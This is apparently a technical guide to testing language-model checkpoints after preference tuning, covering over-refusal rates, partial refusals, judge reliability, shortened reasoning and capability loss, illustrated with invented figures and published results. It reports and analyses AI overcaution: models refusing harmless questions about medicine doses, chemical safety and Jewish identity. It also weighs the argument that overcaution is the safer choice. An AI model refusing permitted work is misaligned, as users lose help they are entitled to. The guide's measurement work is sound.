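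Other scoring rules define refusal differently. Under the judge instructions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), an answer that only lectures or deflects counts as a refusal, but a poor answer that attempts the task counts as compliance, even with warnings attached. That suits a test of harmful prompts, where a poor attempt may still do damage, but not a test of whether harmless users got help. Yuan and colleagues score a response as a partial refusal when the model says it does not know a fictional character's passport number, although that may be true. A team comparing its results with published ones has to compare the scoring rules first.

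Counting partial refusals can change which model looks better. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared an unmodified model with two safety-trained versions. One had ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the other used their own method, UpSafe°C, which adds components trained on safety data and a router that controls when they are used. They tested all three on OR-Bench's hard subset and 1,000 MORBench prompts, all of them harmless.

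| Test set | Model | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal | Both kinds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | Unmodified | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% | 28.4% |
| OR-Bench | Fine-tuned | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| OR-Bench | UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% | 39.8% |
| MORBench | Unmodified | 96.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| MORBench | Fine-tuned | 87.6% | 0.2% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| MORBench | UpSafe°C | 90.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.5% |

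On OR-Bench, UpSafe°C has a full-refusal rate of 30%, which is well below the 40% for fine-tuning and not far above the unmodified model's rate. When partial refusals are included, its advantage over fine-tuning shrinks to about one point, which could easily be noise on a set of this size. On MORBench, it still has an advantage of about three points. A tester who reported only full refusals would therefore miss most of the regression that UpSafe°C caused on OR-Bench, where its total refusal rate rose 11 points above the unmodified model's.

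Some of those partial refusals may still be useful. Sun and colleagues point out that such an answer can address the harmless reading of a request while declining the rest. Its length doesn't show whether it is useful. On OR-Bench, the median length was 2,227 characters for partial refusals, 2,787 for full answers and 48 for full refusals. A tester looking for unusually short answers would find the full refusals and miss nearly all the partial ones. Someone has to read a sample and judge whether the user got what they needed.

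### Errors of keyword lists and judges

A keyword list is the easiest way to count refusals. *INSEP* searches the first 150 characters of a reply for 23 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". This method will miss a refusal that starts with two friendly sentences, and it will wrongly flag "I'm sorry you're in pain. The usual dose is...".

The keyword count can therefore be too low or too high. Using the same keyword list on both checkpoints does not fix this, because preference tuning can change how a model phrases its refusals. If the chosen answers in the safety pairs say "Let's talk about something else", the tuned checkpoint may refuse more often while the keyword count falls. The list is useful as a quick check during training, as long as someone compares its counts with hand labels for each checkpoint separately.

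Judge models are better at recognising refusals than at recognising harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different developers. Across models and benchmarks, the correlation between the judges' rates was 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, one judge's harmful compliance rate was ten times the other's (1.12% against 0.11%). The judges disagreed most about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A tester labelling flips needs judges to agree on each answer, and a high correlation between overall rates does not show that they do.

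The paper also reports that a person checked 50 cases on which the judges disagreed, agreeing with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41. These figures cannot both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case, because the person could then agree with at most one judge per case, and the two counts add up to 88. The check is therefore weak evidence that either judge is accurate.

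Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, uses two judge models to reduce the influence of any single judge. Both come from different model families than the model under test, and they are shown the request and the answer but not which model wrote it. An answer counts as a refusal only when both judges label it one. This rule leaves out unclear cases, so a tester who adopts it should report how many there were and read some of them. Partial refusals are likely to be common among them.

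Jordan also records blocks by the provider's filter separately from the model's refusals, and a team whose product has a filter should do the same. Preference tuning doesn't change the filter, so a block on the incoming prompt is not a regression in the checkpoint. Such a block can also hide a regression, because the model never answers the prompt.

### Two bad topics behind a modest average

In the invented example, the team runs both checkpoints on 400 harmless but sensitive prompts, 50 on each of eight topics. Refusals rise from 12 (3%) to 36 (9%). The tuned checkpoint refuses 27 prompts that the baseline answered and answers 3 that the baseline refused. The paired 95% interval for the increase is about 3.4 to 8.6 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone might still consider 9% acceptable because the prompts were chosen to be difficult.

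The breakdown by topic looks quite different.

| Topic | Prompts | New refusals | Share newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine doses | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Chemical safety | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| The other six topics | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| All | 400 | 27 | 6.8% |

Questions about doses and chemical safety account for 21 of the 27 new refusals. Nearly a quarter of the dose questions now get a refusal instead of an answer, while the other six topics have hardly changed. An average over all eight topics obscures this because it combines the 100 prompts from the two badly affected topics with 300 that are mostly fine. With only 50 prompts per topic, the rates are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval is about 14–37% for doses and 10–31% for chemical safety, so the team cannot tell which is worse.

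The average also depends on the team's decision to give each topic 50 prompts. Suppose 40% of users' sensitive requests concern doses, 10% chemical safety and 50% the rest. The share newly refused would then be 0.4 × 24% + 0.1 × 18% + 0.5 × 2%, or about 12%, nearly twice the figure for the suite. If users hardly ever asked about doses or chemical safety, it would be closer to 2%. A topic's share of traffic should not be the only consideration, though, because someone asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may need the answer at once.

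Averages hide losses in the same way. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. The older Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. The contrast prompts that vary only the group mentioned can expose such a gap.

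The team also runs 300 harmful prompts. Refusals rise from 270 to 291, or from 90% to 97%, so the number of harmful requests that get some other response falls from 30 to 9, as the safety pairs were meant to achieve. The team also needs to break these results down by topic. If most of the gain is in requests for dangerous doses and poisonous mixtures, the training that increased refusals of harmless questions on those two topics also reduced harm there. If most of it is in fraud and hacking, refusing questions about painkillers did not contribute to it, and the team may be able to keep the gain without those refusals.

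### Refusal rates of current models

In system cards, the documents published with a new release, some developers report how often their models refuse harmless requests. Such a rate is useful as a rough reference only if the developer also describes the prompts and states whether partial refusals count and whether the provider's filter was on. The three-way table shows that counting or excluding partial refusals can change a rate by almost ten points. Different prompts can change it much more, so a team should not base its acceptable refusal rate on another developer's card.

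Tests are easier to interpret when they give several developers' models the same prompts. In August 2026, Jordan gave six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 prompts from ten public sets, 5,914 of them from the harmless part. The models refused almost none of the prompts in the older over-refusal sets. Jordan then sampled four more answers to each refused prompt outside the harmful set. Each model refused between 9 and 144 of these prompts in some of the new samples but not in others, so a single refusal does not mean that a model always refuses that prompt.

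Older sets such as XSTest are still useful for regression testing, although they can no longer rank the best models because nearly all of them score high. If the baseline refuses almost none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and the tuned checkpoint refuses 15, the comparison shows that refusals have broadened. But a checkpoint can show no regression on XSTest and still refuse more of the harder safe prompts, so the team needs a newer set as well.

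### Are the added refusals a fair price?

The tuned checkpoint in the invented example refuses 24 more harmless prompts, but it also refuses 21 more harmful ones. One can argue that this is an improvement because it is safer for a model to be somewhat overcautious than too permissive. A person who gets an unnecessary refusal can rephrase the question or ask a pharmacist, but nobody can take back instructions for a poison once the model has given them.

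There is evidence that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In Lu and colleagues' training runs, refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless but alarming ones rose together. Of the four models that Yuan and colleagues tested, the two that refused the fewest safe prompts (4% and 5%) also refused fewer unsafe ones (81% and 84%). Qwen2-VL, which refused the most safe prompts, refused 91% of the unsafe ones. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, when the harmless training examples were less like the triggers, the model made more unnecessary refusals but also complied with fewer harmful requests.

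Al Hasan and Biswas, by contrast, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their models ($r = -0.03$), and they conclude that the two are effectively independent. The result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which has by far the highest over-refusal rate and also complies with many harmful requests. Without it, the paper's OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.4, as one would expect if greater caution prevented some harmful compliance. That figure is uncertain because there are so few models. Comparing models also cannot show what happens when a team trains one model to be more cautious, since differences in skill between developers could hide a trade-off that each of them faces.

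Some models do well on both measures, which is stronger evidence that the trade-off is not fixed. Qwen-2.5-7B refused under 1% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues improved Gemma-7B on both measures by changing how it learned from the same kinds of data. The model answered 70% of OR-Bench's hard prompts instead of 62%, and its score on a set of harmful requests rose from 90% to 97%. Some trade-off may remain even with the best training, but a team that has tried only one set of pairs has no reason to think it has reached that limit.

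The safety gained from added refusals also varies widely. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same 1,915 safety examples, nearly half of them harmless. The table shows two of the models. The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge did not give the worst rating.

| Model | Safety score, before and after | XSTest prompts answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
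| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.1% → 99.7% | 96.4% → 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.7% → 98.1% | 86.4% → 68.0% |

Both models lost 16 to 19 points on XSTest. The second became far safer on these direct requests, but the first, which was already near the top of the scale, gained less than 3 points. A developer could reasonably accept the XSTest loss for the second model but not for the first.

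The invented totals of 24 and 21 look balanced because the suite has almost as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, but real traffic may contain proportionally fewer harmful requests. Suppose 10,000 requests include 400 that are sensitive but harmless and 10 that are harmful. At the suite's rates, the tuned checkpoint would refuse 24 more of the harmless requests but only 0.7 more of the harmful ones, or about 34 unnecessary refusals for each harmful request it newly refuses. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful requests concerned mass poisoning, but probably not if they were for mildly offensive poems.

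So the new refusals of harmless questions are justified only if the harm prevented is serious enough and no checkpoint that refuses fewer harmless questions would prevent it equally well. The team can test the second condition by running the same harmless and harmful prompts on an earlier checkpoint from the same run, or on one whose preference pairs included harmless questions about doses and chemicals. If that checkpoint also refuses about 291 of the 300 harmful prompts but answers most of the dose questions, the 21 new refusals in the two topics were unnecessary.

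## Checking whether correct reasoning has been cut short

In the invented example, the chosen answer in each of the 3,000 safety pairs is a refusal after brief thinking. Training on these pairs may have taught the model to think less about everything, including mathematics. On the 500 mathematics items, mean thinking length fell from 6,200 to 3,900 tokens, and accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. The team now has to find out whether the shorter thinking caused the drop in accuracy.

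### Harmless and harmful shortening

Reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs, and cutting the excess is an improvement. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a small model kept questioning its own answer to 1 + 1.

In the earlier question about multiples of 3 or 5, suppose the baseline subtracts the 6 double-counted numbers, gets 47, and then repeats the whole calculation three times. A checkpoint can drop the repeats and still answer 47, using fewer tokens. If it drops the subtraction, its reasoning is also shorter, but it has regressed because it now answers 53.

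Reasoning often contains a lot that could be removed. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question in a mathematics set and sorted them by length. A seven-billion-parameter model's shorter answers were over 90% accurate and used about 2,200 tokens per question, compared with its average of about 7,000 on the same questions. The longest answers were the least accurate, but this doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model that has gone wrong tends to keep working on the problem.

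A final check of the answer is harder to classify because it changes nothing on most items but catches a mistake on a few. If tuning removes the check, no single answer will look obviously worse, and the loss will appear only as a small fall in accuracy over many items.

### How pairs teach brevity

The most direct way is to choose the shorter answer. Hong and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all 16 times, and paired the shortest answer (chosen) with the longest (rejected). About 800 such pairs were enough. Plain DPO cut the length of answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 33%, and accuracy hardly moved (92.2% to 92.0%). Their own loss, length-controlled preference optimisation, cut it by 52%, with accuracy at 91.4%:

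$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right), \qquad p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so $p$ is an average probability per token ($p_w$ for the chosen answer, $p_l$ for the rejected one). The loss uses neither a reference model nor $\beta$.

Ordinary DPO sums log probabilities over all the tokens instead, which gives long answers more influence. Suppose the chosen answer has 500 tokens and the rejected one 5,000. Lowering the log probability of each rejected token by 0.01 changes the log ratio by 50, which adds 5 to the margin when $\beta$ is 0.1. For the chosen answer to have the same effect, the log probability of each of its tokens would have to rise by 0.1. The easiest way to widen the margin is therefore to make the tokens of long thinking slightly less likely everywhere.

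General-purpose preference pairs can also shorten a model's reasoning on mathematics. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback and a second public dataset, keeping only those in which the chosen answer was both shorter and better. This shortened Qwen3-8B's thinking by 19.3% on school and competition mathematics, with about the same accuracy.

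Training a model on answers written without thinking can also shorten its thinking when thinking is switched on. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report by the Nanbeige LLM Lab on a small reasoning model, describes two stages of reinforcement learning with a reward model, the second mainly on answers written without thinking. During the second stage, the model's average output on a long-document benchmark with thinking switched on fell from 13,791 to 7,915 tokens, while accuracy rose from 53% to 57%. In the invented example, the 8,000 chat pairs might also have shortened the thinking, so the team cannot assume that the safety pairs are to blame.

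### Refusals after a few words of thinking

The clearest warning about safety data comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful prompts in two ways. In one dataset, each prompt had a short, fixed piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the answers came with long thinking. The table gives accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks and the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. (AIME is a mathematics contest with 30 problems.)

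| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short thinking and refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long-thinking safety data | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The long-thinking data lowered scores by only 7 points on average, but removed much less of the harm. Two other reasoning models lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on the short refusals. With SafeChain, one lost 8 points and the other only 1, possibly because a closely related model generated SafeChain. That possibility is also a reason to rewrite safety data in the model's own words.

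These were supervised runs that made five passes over safety examples alone, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to the loss from preference tuning, where safety pairs are usually mixed with others. The two datasets also differ in more than the length of their thinking. The checks below are meant to determine whether the model stopped thinking too soon on the benchmark problems or was damaged in some other way, since accuracy alone is not enough to tell.

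### When both answers become less likely

Preference pairs with a shorter chosen answer are also prone to likelihood displacement, because the two answers often contain nearly the same steps. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,000 such pairs through DPO training. Both answers became less likely in 75.4% of pairs and more likely in 21.2%. Only 3.4% changed as intended, with the chosen answer becoming more likely and the rejected one less likely.

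Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log probabilities. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log probabilities roughly in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall when $\|g_w\|^2 < \langle g_w, g_l \rangle < \|g_l\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are their respective gradients. This happens when the two gradients have a large inner product and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. A long rejected answer probably makes this more likely, since more tokens contribute to its gradient.

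Displacement also hurt reasoning. In a seven-billion-parameter model, plain DPO on pairs with short chosen answers lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500. When Pan and colleagues trained on the same pairs with an extra term that keeps the chosen answers likely, accuracy was 55.8% on AIME and 92.8% on MATH-500, and correct answers were slightly shorter than with plain DPO. The AIME difference is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, but MATH-500 shows the same pattern. If the pattern is real, the loss came from how plain DPO used the pairs, since the model could reason at least as briefly without losing accuracy.

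### Thinking tokens on items that both checkpoints solve

The tester should first check how much the thinking has shortened, counting thinking tokens only on items that both checkpoints get right, because more obvious averages can mislead.

Wrong answers tend to be long, so average length over all items reflects accuracy as well as how much a checkpoint reasons. Averaging over each checkpoint's own correct answers can also mislead, because the checkpoints may solve different problems. Suppose the baseline solves an easy problem in 2,000 tokens and a hard one in 10,000, for a mean of 6,000. If the tuned checkpoint uses the same number of tokens on each problem but gets the hard one wrong, its mean over correct answers is 2,000, which looks like a two-thirds cut in reasoning but comes only from failing the hard problem.

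The measured drop in length can depend heavily on which answers are included in the average. In Pan and colleagues' plain DPO run, the average length on MATH-500 fell by 25% across each model's correct answers, but by only 12% across all answers.

For each item that both checkpoints solve, the tester divides the new number of thinking tokens by the old one and reports the median ratio, because a few very long answers can dominate a mean but barely affect a median. The spread is also worth reporting, since a median ratio of 0.7 could mean that almost every item got 30% shorter, or that many items stayed the same while others lost nearly all their thinking. The second pattern is more worrying, so the tester should read some of the items with the lowest ratios.

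In the invented example, mean thinking on the 300 easy items falls from 3,000 to 1,500 tokens, and each checkpoint solves 288 of them (96%), so at least 276 items are solved by both. The other 24 could account for the whole drop only if thinking on them fell by an average of 18,750 tokens per item, so the model is almost certainly thinking less on items it still gets right.

### Accuracy and length by difficulty

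A category-wide average can hide worse performance on the hardest items, which usually need the most reasoning. The tester should group items by difficulty using the baseline's results, such as how often it solves each item in several attempts. The comparison should then use new baseline attempts. Otherwise, an item the baseline solved by luck could be grouped as easy, and the tuned model's failure on it would look like a regression.

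| Mathematics items (invented) | Baseline right | Tuned right | Baseline thinking | Tuned thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (300) | 288 (96%) | 288 (96%) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Hard (200) | 132 (66%) | 112 (56%) | 11,000 | 7,500 |
| All (500) | 420 (84%) | 400 (80%) | 6,200 | 3,900 |

The whole net loss is in the hard items, where accuracy fell by 10 points. Even at its widest, which assumes all 60 changed items were hard, the 95% interval for that fall would run from 2.5 to 17.5 points. On the easy items, the model's reasoning was half as long but accuracy did not fall, so most of what it dropped there was probably repetition. Reasoning on the hard items shortened by only about a third, so a tester who looked for the largest percentage cut would have investigated the easy items instead.

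Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small model with reinforcement learning and counted any answer over a tight token limit as wrong. Another of their methods, LASER-D, gives a bonus to correct answers below a target length and sets longer targets for harder problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
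| None | 28.9% | 15,956 | 83.9% | 5,042 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 24.8% | 4,465 | 81.8% | 1,795 |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 19.2% | 2,481 | 77.7% | 1,054 |
| LASER-D | 34.2% | 5,750 | 84.2% | 1,872 |

With the 4,096-token limit, the model lost a third of its accuracy on AIME but only 7% on MATH-500. The limits affected the harder problems more often because, before training, over 75% of the AIME answers were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. LASER-D also removed almost two thirds of the tokens on both benchmarks, but accuracy rose. The amount of shortening is therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy, which depends on whether the model keeps the reasoning it needs for hard problems.

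Hong and colleagues' pairs came close to this without treating hard problems differently. After training with their loss, the seven-billion-parameter model used less than half as many tokens at every difficulty level of MATH-500, with accuracy roughly preserved. Before training, it had spent more tokens on the easiest level than on the next two, but afterwards length rose steadily with difficulty. The largest drop in accuracy on their six benchmarks was on AIME, from 51.5% to 48.8%. A smaller model gained 0.4 points on AIME, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect on accuracy.

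### Answers cut off by the limit

A checkpoint that produces shorter reasoning will reach the token limit less often. This benefits users if they have the same limit, but it can hide a loss of reasoning, because newly finished answers to some items offset new mistakes on others in the overall score.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly on mathematics problems, then tested it on other tasks. Its answers to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, became 32% shorter and its score rose by 3.7 points. The researchers attribute the gain to the length limit on answers, because about 18% of the answers that had exceeded the limit now fit within it. The same checkpoint had lost about 3 points on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

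The Nanbeige results are the best case for shorter thinking after preference tuning, so it matters how much the limit explains them. "Bad cases" in the table are answers that exceeded the limit or had a broken format.

| LiveCodeBench, thinking on | Before | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 68.5% | 72.1% |
| Bad cases | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Average tokens | 25,905 | 16,781 | 15,182 |

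At least some of the improvement seems to come from better reasoning, not just from fewer answers lost to the limit or the format. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points while bad cases fell by 6.5, so the drop in bad cases could explain nearly all of the gain only if every former bad case became a correct answer. Before the tuning, the model solved about 70% of the problems on which it gave a usable answer, and at that rate the former bad cases would add about 4.5 points. In the second stage, accuracy rose by 3.6 points when only 1 point of bad cases was left to remove. The reward model had favoured correct answers and penalised repetition, which may be why the model lost mainly text it did not need.

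The tester counts how many answers reach the output length limit for each checkpoint and difficulty group, then reruns those items on both checkpoints with a much higher limit. If the baseline's lead grows, the original limit was hiding part of the regression. Leaving out the cut-off items would remove many of the hard ones, where shorter thinking does the most damage.

### Steps moved into the final answer

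Thinking tokens may drop only because the model now works through the problem in its final answer. No reasoning is lost in that case, but the user has to read a much longer answer, and a program that expects a short one may fail. Preference pairs could cause this shift if the chosen answers explain every step to the reader after little thinking. Li and colleagues guard against it by applying their length penalty to the thinking and the final answer together.

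As in the audit of the pairs, the tester should count the two parts separately, then look at some items where one part got shorter and the other got longer. If the answer key includes a worked solution, the tester can list the steps an item needs and check whether each appears anywhere in the response. For the counting question, the list would be 33, 20, the subtraction of 6, and 47.

Counting steps automatically is less reliable. Pan and colleagues count each block of text separated by blank lines as a step. When they trained on pairs chosen for low token counts, the correct answers to AIME problems fell from 7,346 to 6,144 tokens but rose from 253 to 306 steps, because the model had broken its reasoning into smaller pieces. In their training data, the correct solution with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps for only 34% of questions.

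They also had a language model split the thinking into steps and three others label each step by majority vote. After training with the full ChainPrune method, which merges equivalent steps from several solutions before choosing pairs, the number of faulty steps on MATH-500 fell by 58% and the number of redundant steps by 66%. However, the total number of steps halved, so much of that fall would have happened even if the remaining steps were no better. The labels also cover only the steps that are present, so detecting missing steps, the failure that matters most here, requires checking the reasoning against a list of required steps.

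### Backtracking and self-checking

Next the tester checks whether the model still notices and corrects its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues counted seven words and phrases, including "wait", "recheck", "alternatively" and "try again", and had a language model classify the behaviour at each point in the reasoning. During training with a variant of LASER-D, backtracking (giving up one approach for another) fell from over 30% of the classified behaviours to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed about the same. Accuracy on AIME rose by almost 3 points in that run, so most of the lost backtracking was probably unnecessary.

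Verification can remain a stable share of a model's behaviours while the number of checks falls. The answers in that run shrank to about a third of their former length. If the number of behaviours shrank in proportion, the model checked its work about a third as often per problem. A regression test should report the number of checks per answer as well as the share.

Keyword counts also depend on writing style. One model that Li and colleagues trained used words such as "but" less often as its answers got shorter, and it replaced full sentences with notes like "cosine even, sine odd". A model that writes this way might check its result with just "47 ok", which a keyword count would miss.

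A planted mistake tests the ability more directly. The tester starts the thinking with a partly worked solution that contains an error, such as "33 + 20 = 53, so there are 53 such numbers", and lets each checkpoint continue. If the baseline corrects the count in 80 of 100 such items and the tuned checkpoint in only 50, tuning has weakened its self-checking, whatever words it uses. (These figures are invented too.)

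### Making the new checkpoint think longer

The tuned checkpoint might fail the hard items because it stops thinking too early or because it can no longer carry out the steps. To find out which, the tester reruns it with budget forcing. Whenever the model is about to write the marker that ends its thinking, the software blocks the marker and inserts a word such as "Wait", until the thinking reaches a set length. A sensible length is the baseline's median on the same item, because a longer one would give the tuned checkpoint more thinking than the baseline typically had.

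In the invented example, the baseline solves 132 of the 200 hard items and the tuned checkpoint solves 112. When made to think longer, the tuned checkpoint solves 126. This narrows the gap from 20 items to 6, so most of the loss looks like early stopping. The remaining gap is 3% of the group, which is too small to show that the checkpoint has lost any ability.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many items changed in each direction. If 24 items went from wrong to right in the rerun and 10 went from right to wrong, the exact McNemar p-value would be about 0.02. With 40 and 26, the net gain would still be 14 items, but the p-value would be 0.11.

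Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The first is to rerun the tuned checkpoint without forcing, to see how much the score changes by chance. This rerun and the forced one both have to include all 200 items. If the tester reran only the 88 failures, the score could only rise, because some failures would pass by chance and none of the 112 successes could fail. The second control is to force the baseline to think longer too, since extra thinking might help any model. If the baseline rose from 132 to 140 and the gap between the two forced runs was 14 items, forcing would have narrowed the original 20-item gap by only 6.

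A rerun that fails to help is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. The model might fill the extra tokens with repetition, or treat "Wait" as a sign that its correct answer was wrong. Before concluding that the ability is lost, the tester should check some of the added thinking for new steps.

Even a complete recovery does not remove the regression, because users will get the checkpoint that solves 112 hard items unless the team changes how that checkpoint runs. The result does help the team decide what to repair, since a model that stops too early needs different training from one that has lost the ability to solve the problem.

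### How far shortening can go

The damage may not grow smoothly as thinking gets shorter. Li and colleagues penalised long answers only on problems that the model had just solved in all eight attempts. The penalty was zero up to the median length of those answers and grew to a full point at the longest. Early in training the cost was small:

| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy on AIME |
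|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 points |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 points |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 points |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 points |

When training continued for long enough, accuracy collapsed in every run, whatever the model or data mixture. The collapsed models gave wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning.

Their explanation is that failing a problem avoids the length penalty, although under their formula a correct answer never scores below a wrong one. Training compares each answer with the others to the same problem, so it discourages a long correct answer among shorter correct ones but neither encourages nor discourages answers in a group that are all wrong. DPO has no such reward, so this cause does not carry over to training on pairs, but the symptom is still easy to test for. The tester can track the share of answers with almost no thinking at each saved checkpoint, which may reveal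 an increase while the mean length still looks reasonable.

Shortening also carries over to tasks outside the training data. Li and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but answers to science questions became 35% shorter and responses on an instruction-following test became 23% shorter, with accuracy changing by less than a point on each. When they shortened a much larger model's thinking on software repair tasks, it used 67% fewer tokens and half as many rounds of tool use, and it completed 70.3% of the tasks, down from 72.1%.

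Shortening a model's reasoning can harm more than its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues compared models with shortened reasoning to their own baselines on three other measures: giving safe answers to 400 harmful requests (HarmBench), answering questions correctly in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX), and identifying when a text does not answer a question (FaithEval). The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train a model to keep to a length budget, and TokenSkip leaves out less important reasoning tokens.

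| Method | Safe answers | Languages | Admits no answer | Tokens on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 682 |
| L1 | 58.8% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 553 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% | 500 |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% | 880 |
| DPO on shorter, better answers | 65.0% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 648 |

L1 lost 10 points of safety while improving on the other two measures. TokenSkip lost the most on the multilingual tests. How a method shortens the thinking seems to matter more than how much it shortens it, since response length does not explain the safety results. TokenSkip gave the shortest responses to harmful requests but lost much less safety than L1. The prompt "Be concise" made those responses longer, and safety still fell by almost 6 points.

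The DPO model stayed close to the baseline on all three. Its safety loss of 3.8 points (about 15 prompts) could be noise, since the standard error of a single score on 400 prompts is already 2.3 points. Two other models trained on the same pairs became safer than their baselines, one by more than 10 points. But this DPO run also had only a mild effect on reasoning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen3-8B's thinking got 4.5% and 6.7% longer, and it solved one fewer problem on each.

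The ability that suffers also depends on the model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 left safety almost unchanged, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model identified as unanswerable fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. If tuning has shortened a model's thinking, the team should therefore repeat these tests on its own checkpoint, even when math performance has not dropped and the method looks harmless in published results.

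## Checking for capabilities lost outside the preference data

In the invented example, no preference pair involves mathematics, other languages, long documents or tool calls. Preference tuning can still damage these abilities, so the team has to test each one directly.

The best-documented case is Yuan's model for company filings. Yuan set the tolerance and scoring rules before most of the runs and repeated the training with eight random seeds. The results differed greatly across the three tasks Yuan tested.

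### Three tasks with different losses

Qwen3.5-4B went through SFT on 862 examples of work with filings, then DPO using a set of 647 preference pairs, of which Yuan held back 98 for checking. In 447 pairs, the chosen answer was a long analytical passage and the rejected one was a shorter version without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, the chosen answer was a correct tool call and the rejected one was the same call with the wrong tool name.

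Each task had 160 test items. For extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's ticker symbol, the section and the filing date in JSON. For tool calls, it writes the tool's name and arguments, also in JSON. For routing, it replies with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE, and nothing else. The tolerance was 5 points in either direction.

| Task | Preference pairs | Baseline | After tuning | Change in points | 90% interval over items | Result |
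|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | None | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calls | 200 | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | None | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

A task counted as equivalent only if it passed both with seeds as the observations and with items as the observations. Tool calls passed over seeds (interval −4.56 to −2.47) but failed over items. The eight runs lost 45 answers in total, on only 17 different items, and five of those items accounted for 28 of the losses. The item-level interval allows for the fact that another set of 160 items might contain more or fewer of these fragile items.

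### Why coverage was a poor guide

The model kept its accuracy on extraction, which had no preference pairs, but lost some accuracy on tool calls, which had 200. Coverage in the preference data therefore did not predict which task would get worse.

Of the 45 lost answers, 35 had the wrong ticker symbol, 7 used the wrong tool and 3 broke the format. The tool-call pairs may have given incomplete protection because both answers in each pair had identical arguments, so preferring one to the other taught the model nothing about getting the ticker right. However, an extra term in the loss, meant to keep chosen answers likely, did train on the whole call. A coverage map for this model would need separate entries for choosing a tool and filling in its arguments.

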